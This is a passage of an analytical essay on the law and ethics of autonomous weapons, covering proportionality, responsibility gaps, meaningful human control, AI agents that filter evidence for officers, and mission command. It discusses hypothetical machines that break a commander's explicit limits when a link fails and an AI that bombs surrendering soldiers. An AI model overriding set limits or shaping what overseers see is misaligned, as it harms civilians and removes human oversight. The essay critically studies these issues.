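The legal argument rests mainly on two articles of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 contains the proportionality rule, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Neither article sets a number of deaths that counts as excessive.

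Suppose a missile launcher is in a disused quarry, with no civilians within a kilometre. The commander has clear pictures, an available aircraft and two hours to spare. She has almost nothing to weigh, and a program could apply the rules here about as well as she could.

If there is a school 150 metres from the quarry, she needs to know whether the children are in class, when they go home, and whether a smaller bomb would spare the building. If they leave at one o'clock, she loses little by waiting an hour, and Article 57 arguably obliges her to wait. What the launcher is about to do also matters, as it did with the farmhouse.

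If the launcher will drive off in ten minutes, waiting may mean losing it. She has to estimate her chance of finding it again and the damage it could do before then. An army with three more aircraft over the area can probably let it go, but one that has lost it twice this week, and had a town hit each time, may decide differently about the same launcher and the same school.

Suppose instead that the vehicle may be a crane, and she thinks it is 70 per cent likely to be a launcher. She can't just reduce the military advantage by 30 per cent and go ahead. Article 57 requires her to verify the target if she can, so she might spend five of her ten minutes getting a picture from another angle. She also hadn't counted the driver, who may be a civilian.

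An engineer could still write a formula that, for example, permits a strike if the target's value in points is at least ten times the expected number of civilian deaths. If a launcher is worth 50 points, the program will accept up to five deaths. But each change to the story alters what the launcher is worth, and somebody has to decide by how much. Arkin's ethical governor also relies on people to rate the target's importance before the mission.

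None of this shows that people weigh these things well. Two careful commanders might disagree about the school, and the law allows for that because the test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. According to The Cove, this test is part of the legal standard common to American, British and NATO policies on military AI. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. Articles 51 and 57 do not mention compassion, but they do require somebody to have weighed the expected harm against the advantage.

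### Judging in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can do this weighing before launch, by limiting where, when and against what the weapon can act. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues that a machine's choice of target isn't morally flawed merely because a machine made it. According to *A case for "killer robots"*, she proposes that people should use their own moral reasoning to set the weapon's limits. Within those limits, the weapon could cause almost only permissible harm without being capable of sophisticated moral reasoning.

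When a commander sets those bounds, her judgement has to hold for every place the weapon could strike. Suppose staff know of ten places where the launcher might stop. They expect a strike to kill nobody at eight of them, two civilians at the ninth, and 30 at the tenth, which is beside the school. The average is 3.2 deaths, fewer than the four she would accept to destroy a launcher, but she must still exclude the tenth place. If the launcher stopped there, the munition would carry out a strike that she would have refused.

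The judgement to kill also has to stay correct until the weapon strikes. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who defends fire-and-forget weapons, describes the objection that a person should decide at the "last reconsideration moment", just before the weapon kills. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who wrote that under the law a human at the end of the chain is expected to make the last assessment of proportionality.

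Accepted weapons don't always meet that standard. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour is in the air for 75 minutes, and without a data link nobody can reconsider the attack during that time. Its users therefore choose targets that are unlikely to change much before it arrives. Users of a munition that searches an area have to make the stronger assumption that nothing important will change anywhere it might strike. That may be safe for an hour over open sea, but in a town a family can move into an empty building the same afternoon.

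In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from his experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching at the roadside might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

So the law seems to require human judgement about each attack, though not necessarily in the last seconds of the attack. Much depends on what counts as one attack. A commander who sends a munition over one quarry for twenty minutes has plausibly decided on an attack under Article 57. If an army treats a month of searching across a province as a single attack, the article provides almost no protection.

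### Acting for the right reasons

Even a lawful weapon could be wrong to use if anyone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue this in a 2015 paper discussed in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015). They first claim that moral judgement can't be codified, or reduced to a complete list of rules. They cite John McDowell, who held that however carefully someone wrote such a list, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. If programs can only follow lists of rules, they can't exercise moral judgement.

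Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, replies that programmers needn't write the rules, because machine learning can infer them from large sets of examples. But people still have to judge which examples are right. Analysts can sometimes find out later whether a lorry was a launcher, but no later evidence can settle whether four deaths were excessive. The program would learn to imitate the people who labelled the examples, and would reproduce their errors if they had been too ready to kill. Imitation might work for ordinary cases, but it is least reliable in the unusual ones that McDowell had in mind.

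The blog also compares a hypothetical soldier, who has sound moral judgement but is slow and selects the wrong targets 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but selects the wrong targets 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to argue that the soldier should be sent. Purves and colleagues concede some of this and rely instead on the claim about reasons.

One argument for requiring human judgement uses the example of a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets, yet we would still be uneasy about having him in the army. If that unease is justified, motives matter even when conduct is faultless, and a machine has no motives.

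However, the racist has a bad reason for killing, and the machine has none. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would count in favour of replacing them with machines.

A guided missile doesn't act for reasons either when it steers towards a lorry, but we don't object, because the pilot who fired it had reasons. A commander who sends a munition to destroy launchers before they can fire on a city also has a good reason. Purves and colleagues can answer that the pilot chose this lorry, while the munition selects its target by itself. But a gunner who shells a wood because enemy troops are hiding there doesn't choose which of them will die. Her reason applies to everyone she expects to find there. The commander's reason can likewise apply to whatever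 the munition attacks, provided that she has confined it to an area where it will find only launchers.

Purves and colleagues also accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection. They grant that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians might be morally better than an ordinary one, even though it would select its victims without the right reasons. Their argument therefore gives armies a reason to prefer human soldiers, but it can't support a ban if machines would save many lives.

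Skerker and colleagues have since offered another basis for the objection. In their view, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only by beings who can reason morally and understand the value of a life. An officer can't pass her permission to kill to a machine that lacks this understanding, they argue, so she breaks an implicit contract with enemy soldiers by sending it. This would explain why people accept cruise missiles but not autonomous drones. But the contract is unwritten, so its terms can't be checked. If both armies used such drones for years, soldiers might be said to have accepted them. The paper also leaves aside the harder case of conscripts. It aims to explain an aversion that many people feel, not to convert sceptics, and it explains that aversion better than most papers do.

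### Mercy and refusal

A person who can act for reasons can also find a reason not to fire. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who had a lawful target in their sights and didn't want to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers with both hands. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette and couldn't kill him. He offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused. Robert Graves disliked the idea of shooting a German who was taking a bath, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the man.

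The law allowed these soldiers either to fire or to hold back, so their stories don't show that a lawful attack needs a human at the trigger. They do suggest that mercy is harder to decide on in advance than proportionality. An army could program a weapon to spare men who are bathing, but nobody listing such exceptions would think to include a man holding up his trousers or lighting a cigarette.

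The law requires soldiers to refuse a plainly criminal order. Some soldiers at My Lai did, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American troops and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. A massacre carried out by hand requires many soldiers to take part or look on, and any of them might refuse or report it. If each of 100 soldiers had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If two technicians could do the same killing with machines, the chance would be 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 per cent.

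Soldiers don't decide independently whether to refuse an order, because they copy and fear one another. At My Lai, some soldiers refused to take part, but the killing went on for hours. Still, people's ability to refuse is a stronger reason to keep them involved than their capacity for mercy. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software designed to block unlawful attacks, wouldn't stop a government that had planned the crime itself. Decision-support software can also weaken the check that refusal provides, if it lets a small targeting cell do work that used to require hundreds of people.

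### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that they want to surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

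He thinks an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If there were nobody to prosecute, the laws of war would also lose much of their force.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may do things that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

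Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the aircraft he imagines makes its own decisions, which the officer's orders influence but do not determine. He argues that punishing the officer becomes less fair the more the aircraft chooses its own targets.

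Sparrow argues that we can hold the machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but it is hard to see how the aircraft would suffer. If it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step, but no weapon in service today could plausibly be punished.

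Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but can't be held fully responsible for them. An army could assign the blame to the commanding officer, but it might then punish her for something she didn't control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer.

This argument applies to fewer weapons than its fame suggests. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A munition that matches lorries to a stored description has no goals of its own, so by his standard its commander remains responsible. Skerker and colleagues also argue that if a machine never committed a crime, it would be puzzling to object that nobody could be held responsible for its crimes.

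### Negligence, command and the state

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight. The children may not be fully responsible for the people they killed, but Kony and his adult lieutenants are. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver drive alone is negligent and responsible for the result. A commander who sends out a machine that isn't fit for its task is also negligent, however autonomous the machine is.

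If tests have shown that a munition misidentifies buses as launchers in the rain, a commander who knows this and launches it over a bus route on a wet day is to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody tested it in the rain, the blame shifts towards the officials who approved it. It becomes hard to find anyone who did wrong only if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

Military law also covers superiors who didn't fire the weapon themselves. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol require commanders to prevent and report breaches by the people under them. A superior can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if she knew, or had information from which she should have concluded, that it was about to happen and didn't do what she could to stop it. The Cove uses these articles as the basis for its proposals on accountability for AI-recommended strikes.

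The rules that hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes don't fit autonomous weapons neatly, because a munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Prosecuting the commander for her own decision to launch would be simpler. But war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, such as recklessness, so a court might acquit a commander who was only careless, though her army could still discipline her.

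Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the whole chain of command to settle who is to blame. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, similarly argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle this. Responsibility can be spread among many people without excusing each of them because the others were also involved, since blame isn't a fixed quantity that they divide. If a tester hides a fault and a commander ignores the warning signs, they can both be fully to blame for the same death.

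A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. That includes launching a weapon, whatever its software does next. States also sometimes pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed aboard an Iranian airliner that the Vincennes had shot down. Such payments can help relatives, but they don't provide the responsible individual whom Sparrow thinks relatives are owed.

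Even when people made all the decisions, armies have left relatives with no one to hold responsible. The Pentagon's investigation found no one at fault for a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and her daughter, The Intercept reported. If unpunished deaths made a way of fighting impermissible, the objection would apply to far more than autonomous weapons. Sparrow answers that in such cases people failed to apply a principle of justice, whereas nobody could apply it to deaths caused by the autonomous weapons he describes.

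### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that some killings by robots would leave nobody to blame, but they deny that this must be unjust. They compare the robots to a bridge. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a 7-ton lorry over a bridge rated for 5 tons, the driver is. But it may collapse in a once-in-300-years flood. If the money needed to strengthen it against such a flood could have done more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

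A weapon might meet a proper standard of reliability and still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. Whoever deployed it could owe compensation without deserving blame, as could a company that sells a valuable drug with a rare but serious side effect.

One objection is that civilians on the enemy's side, unlike people who use a bridge, seem to gain nothing from the thing that puts them at risk, in this case the robots. To answer it, Simpson and Müller compare ways of reducing a risk to 20 million people, building on an example from the philosopher James Lenman.

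| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

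Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it exposes a million people to five times the risk they would have faced if nobody had acted, and they could reasonably object. The last policy leaves nobody worse off than before, and Simpson and Müller think robots could do the same. The army's own soldiers would face none of the risk, and enemy civilians would face less than they would from human troops.

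They require that the robots pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. The risk includes all of the army's operations, so the risk from any extra strikes counts against the robots. If a human reviewer would catch some of the robots' errors, the second condition seems to require keeping the reviewer.

An average can also hide a shift in risk. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 of a city's 100,000 civilians, a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. Robots would halve the risk for 99,000 of them but often mistake lorries for launchers, so the city's 1,000 lorry drivers would face a risk of 1 in 50. Expected deaths would fall to about 70, but the drivers would be in 20 times as much danger as they would be with soldiers. They would have a complaint by Simpson and Müller's reasoning. An army that relied on this defence would need to measure the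 risk to different groups of civilians, but the public records needed for even a simple average don't exist.

### Who answers for a strike approved in seconds

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid his problem of responsibility for a time. But he saw a version of it return when a fighter pilot depends on a computer to tell friend from enemy. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer's information is wrong.

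Suppose software identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher, an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, and the vehicle turns out to be a school bus. The record will show that she authorised the strike. If a clear picture of the bus was on her screen and she didn't look, she deserves much of the blame. If she saw only a symbol and a score of 0.94, with no indication that the score came from a two-day-old image, she could hardly have discovered the mistake in time. In that case, the people who designed the screen and accepted it for use are more to blame than she is.

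Her freedom to refuse matters too. The Cove ends its discussion of such approvals by reminding officers, "You can say no." An officer can refuse any single strike, but one who refused all 300 nominations she couldn't check in a shift might soon lose the job to someone faster. If her commander had told her to keep up with the queue, he would share responsibility for what she missed, especially since automation bias makes such mistakes predictable.

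In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility.

It isn't obvious that Ramos did anything blameworthy, since all his information pointed the same way. But his decision was more fully his own than the officer's was hers, because he knew the men who were reporting, had reason to trust them, and could question them. The officer could also say that it was her responsibility, but she would be answering for an assessment she could not examine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

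*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that someone could agree in advance to take the blame for what a machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This might work for a general who decides how the army tests the software, how long reviews last and when to switch the software off. She would have a strong reason to get those decisions right. It would be unfair to a lieutenant on a night shift, who has little prestige and makes none of those decisions. Even the general wouldn't deserve the blame just because she agreed to take it, much as a loan's guarantor has to pay for someone else's default.

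States have agreed in the UN talks that accountability can't be transferred to machines, but armies can still hold the wrong people accountable. If an investigation of the Minab strike stopped at the commander who approved it, it would leave out whoever kept an analyst's correction in a system unconnected to the targeting database, and whoever set the deadline that reportedly shortened the final checks.

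## What counts as human control

Investigators can nearly always find someone who approved a strike, but that person may have controlled very little of it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a hypothetical person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on, with no idea what she is shooting at.

Telling her that the light means "missile launcher" wouldn't give her much more control. She would also need to see the evidence, have time to look at it, and be free not to press. An officer who has 20 seconds to review each name on a list, or who would lose her job for refusing too many, is closer to the position of the woman with the light bulb and has less control than her rank suggests.

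On some views, people can have control without approving each target. At least 30 countries have automatic defences for ships, vehicles or bases, whose crews set the limits and supervise but don't approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count this as control. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro instead hold that a person must always decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

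### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what its promise meant.

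In June 2013, a minister told Parliament that a person always sets the parameters of defensive systems in automatic mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters isn't enough, since nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some. Its 2015 briefing added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

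The 2013 paper set out three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the area, the reason for proposing each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. Someone must take a positive action to start the attack. And these people must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 also wanted control over each attack. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh consideration. People soon began to leave out the reference to attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over an attack. For example, a crew may be able to switch off a munition without knowing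 which lorry it is diving at, and so control the weapon but not the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that weapons already in accepted use could meet. They set three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

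They reject a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, to require "full" awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. They point out that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that they could not recall a stone after launching it.

This is a good reply to the demand for full awareness, but a weaker one to the demand for a way to abort. Little can change in the few seconds a catapult stone is in the air, but if a munition searches for an hour, a school bus could easily arrive in that time.

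### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons. Someone acting under a compulsion lacks this kind of control even though she moves her own hands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people who act through machines, and arrive at two tests.

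The tracking test requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher, but not if a school bus is beside it. A munition that tracks her reasons will turn away when the bus pulls up. If it dives anyway, it fails the test, even if she chose the moment of launch and is watching the video.

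The tracing test requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and her own responsibility for it. A munition would fail if the commander didn't know that it confuses cranes with launchers, and the engineers who did know had no idea that anyone would use it near a building site. The woman with the light bulb fails this test too.

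By these tests, a weapon could be under human control with nobody at the trigger, and having somebody there doesn't guarantee control. The tests are harder to apply to a real army, because a general who wants speed and a lawyer who wants caution give the system different reasons to track. Requiring "at least one person" is also a low bar in an organisation of thousands, because that person may have no say in a particular strike. Both conditions are presented only as necessary, so a system that met them might still not be under meaningful control.

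### Control spread over many people

Even a pilot who drops a bomb may control less than people assume. Horowitz and Scharre explain that in a planned strike on a building, lawyers, staff and commanders have already chosen and approved the target. The pilot flies there, and computers find the building and make sure the bomb hits it. If only the person who releases the weapon can exercise control, this strike involves very little human control, even though many people may have studied the target for weeks.

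The lawyer Merel Ekelhof examined how armed forces run such missions. An early version of her argument, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), asks whether the operator of a crewed aircraft has as much control as people assume. In practice, people at many stages each control part of the attack. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues in response that Article 36's concept of meaningful human control never required physical control of the weapon, and that control includes the processes and doctrine around the weapon.

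Both descriptions fit how armies work, but sharing control also lets each person assume that someone else has checked. Horowitz and Scharre say that relying on others must not mean trusting them blindly. At Minab, some staff reportedly left the checking to the software. An army that spreads control over many people therefore needs someone to make sure that a specific person is responsible for each check.

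### Too vague, or usefully vague

Many accounts of meaningful human control have been proposed, and Ekelhof complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that the phrase could become an "empty platitude". Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* questions whether the concept adds anything to the law of war, which already requires attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects.

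States made similar complaints at a UN consultation in May 2025, according to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025). The United States said that governments understand "human control" and related terms differently. Russia called the wording then under discussion subjective, and South Korea wanted at least a footnote or a page to explain it. The NGO Article 36 replied that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" that more specific rules have to spell out. Brazil said that it was up to the delegations themselves to provide clarity.

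In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe human control as a watchword that spread among people of very different opinions, although even its supporters disagree about what it requires. This vagueness has also been useful, because governments that want a ban and governments that don't can both discuss human control without first settling that dispute.

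They also agree on more than the argument over the term suggests. At the same consultation, Russia listed ways to exercise control, including timely intervention, testing in realistic conditions, and limits on target types, duration, area and scale. Many supporters of the term would accept that list. But Russia also wanted each state to choose its own methods, and an army could then call almost any arrangement control. Outsiders can check such a claim only against recorded measurements.

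### Measures an army could record

Several authors have tried to make the idea practical. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) derives five elements from proposals published between 2013 and 2021. The table pairs the measures that come up most often in this debate with the failures each could prevent.

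| Measure | Failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on target type | The software matches people or vehicles that it can't tell from real targets | The force must attack everything else by slower means |
| Limit on area | The weapon reaches places that nobody has checked | Staff must check the area first, and issue a new order if the target leaves it |
| Limit on duration | The weapon acts on knowledge that is out of date | Staff must check again when the time runs out |
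| Limit on number of strikes | One fault causes many wrong strikes | The force must pause between batches |
| Time to review | People approve targets without really looking | Minutes for each target, or more reviewers |
| Access to the evidence | People trust a score that rests on a bad record | Time to open and read the file |
| Ability to abort | The attack continues after the situation has changed | A delay before impact, and no attack where the link fails |
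| Testing and training | People use the weapon where it works badly, or trust it too much | Little during an attack, but weeks beforehand and after each update |

A limit on the number of strikes matters because the same software error can recur in every strike. Suppose an update causes munitions to misidentify buses as launchers, and the force plans to send out 60 that night. If it sends them all at once, all 60 may hit buses before anyone notices. If it sends five at a time and spends half an hour checking the results of each batch before sending the next, it can stop after five. The checks would add five and a half hours if nothing went wrong.

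An abort button, like an approval button, may not give an operator real control if she has too little time to use it. Suppose a munition gives its operator fifteen seconds to cancel, and she needs four seconds to notice the alert, seven to look and decide, and one to send the command. She can stop one munition with three seconds to spare. If two find targets at the same moment, she would need 24 seconds to deal with both, so one will strike without her having looked. Human Rights Watch said at the 2025 consultation that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to intervene.

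Some of these measures require work before the fighting and others during it. Limits and testing require little work once an attack has begun, so they suit defences that have to react in seconds. But the further ahead people set the limits, the more conditions can change before the attack. Human Rights Watch therefore wants people to exercise control at the time of the attack, while Australia, France and Germany said that direct control isn't always necessary.

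### Three systems compared

The measures give a surprising result for three hypothetical systems. The first is a gun that defends a warship on the open sea. It fires only at objects flying low and fast towards the ship, and the crew switches it on for a twenty-minute alert.

The second is a program that scores everyone in a city for months and sends an officer 300 names each shift. She sees each name with its score and has 20 seconds to approve or refuse it.

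The third is a single-warhead drone that is searching 25 square kilometres for military vehicles. Jamming has cut its link, and it will keep searching for an hour. Its makers tested it in summer, but it is now winter.

| Measure | Ship's gun | Nomination with quick approval | Drone with its link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Good: fast, low and incoming | Poor: people with high scores | Partial: military vehicles |
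| Area | Good: open sea around the ship | Poor: a whole city | Poor: 25 square kilometres |
| Duration | Good: 20 minutes | Poor: months | Partial: one hour |
| Number of strikes | Partial: until the ammunition runs out | Poor: no limit | Good: one |
| Time to review | Poor: none | Poor: 20 seconds | Poor: none |
| Access to evidence | Partial: live radar picture | Poor: a name and a score | Poor: none in flight |
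| Ability to abort | Partial: an off switch, with seconds to use it | Partial: she can refuse a name | Poor: none |
| Testing and training | Good: long trials and regular drills | Poor: nobody has measured its errors | Partial: summer only |

The nomination system provides the least human control of the three, even though it is the only one in which a person approves every strike. The officer can refuse, but she has almost nothing on which to base a refusal. The gun provides the most human control, although nobody approves its shots.

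Counting marks is crude, since one bad failing can matter more than several good features. The drone scores higher than the nomination system mainly because it can strike only once. If the 25 square kilometres included a town, an army shouldn't launch it whatever its total, because that one strike could hit the wrong target. I-beams on a lorry, for example, might look like a missile in the snow.

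The marks also apply to a particular use of a weapon. The warship's gun needs much closer supervision if the ship enters a busy strait with airliners overhead. At the consultation, Ireland suggested that weapons might need less direct control at sea than in towns. Human Rights Watch replied that once a weapon exists, somebody is likely to misuse it or use it elsewhere.

The nomination system would be much better if the officer had ten minutes for each name and could read the whole file. Reviewing 300 names would then take 50 hours instead of one hour and 40 minutes, so one officer could handle 48 in an eight-hour shift. The gun and the drone cannot notice things that nobody thought to write into the limits, but she might notice, for example, that the man with the high score is a clerk.

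### AI agents that choose the evidence

The file helps the officer only if it contains what she needs. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents can make the important decisions before the officer opens the file. Such an agent is a language model that plans its own steps towards a goal, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and tries again. A commander might ask it which of several lorries has a hostage inside. The agent could then search all the video and report that three cameras had recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

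Conventional software pauses for human input at points that people fixed in advance, for instance when its confidence drops below a set level. An agent can decide when to request that input. In one of Davidovic's examples, the agent has a record that tree shade changed the colour of this type of vehicle last time, so it accepts a lower confidence level or sends another sensor. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as things change. By the time the officer sees a proposed target, the agent has chosen where to look, which reports to rely on and what to leave out.

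Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police never told her about his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the police left out explains the mistake. At a minimum, Davidovic wants human judgement to be part of any ordinary explanation of why a target was struck. She calls a final sign-off that doesn't meet this standard "window-dressing".

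Commanders have always relied on what analysts chose to show them, so the problem is partly an old one. But human analysts can explain their choices and answer for them. If an AI agent does their work, that stage no longer involves any human judgement. Developers used judgement when they built and tested the agent, but Davidovic thinks this is too far removed from the strike to explain it, because the agent changes its plans and remembers earlier missions.

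Davidovic's conclusion is too strong for an officer who can search the raw material herself. A prosecutor with the whole police file might find the alibi. But searching takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise so many small decisions without using another AI. Staff could still take a random sample of finished cases and check it for evidence the agent left out. They would learn how often the agent goes wrong, but this wouldn't protect the people in a current strike.

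It is unclear how far armies have gone in using language models this way. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, has a language model at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes plans for agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends tougher testing, and safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. She also advises governments not to count human approval as a safety measure where it can't work.

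### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw almost the opposite lesson from machines that take the initiative. They would replace control with "meaningful human command", a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt. Devitt proposed that commanders write instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients do for their medical care.

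Hepworth and colleagues build on mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies use. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the result she wants, and her subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that control in the older sense needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that armies want from autonomous machines. A machine under command could keep working within its orders when the link fails.

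They illustrate this with an invented story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and instructs the vehicle to consult her if a change would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for permission, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour because her purpose was to save the soldier. She approves when she learns of this.

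Most people would want the vehicle to do this. But it broke an explicit limit because it judged that the purpose mattered more, and the same reasoning is much more dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a missile launcher and to consult her before striking within 200 metres of a house. The drone finds the launcher beside a farmhouse, but the communications link is down. If it reasons like the vehicle, it will attack without consulting her.

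A human lieutenant might make the same choice, but her commander knows her and can have her court-martialled. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust behind mission command doesn't apply to machines, but think a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be enough. To have that confidence in an armed machine, the commander would have to know which limits it will never relax. If it must request approval before striking near a house and gets no reply, it should not fire.

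## The rules that states and suppliers have set

No treaty covers what an armed drone must do when its request for approval gets no reply. Armies get such rules from national policy and, in a few recent cases, from their contracts with software companies. States have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years, and in 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that describes autonomous weapons.

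### National policies

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, sets out American policy. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before forces receive them.

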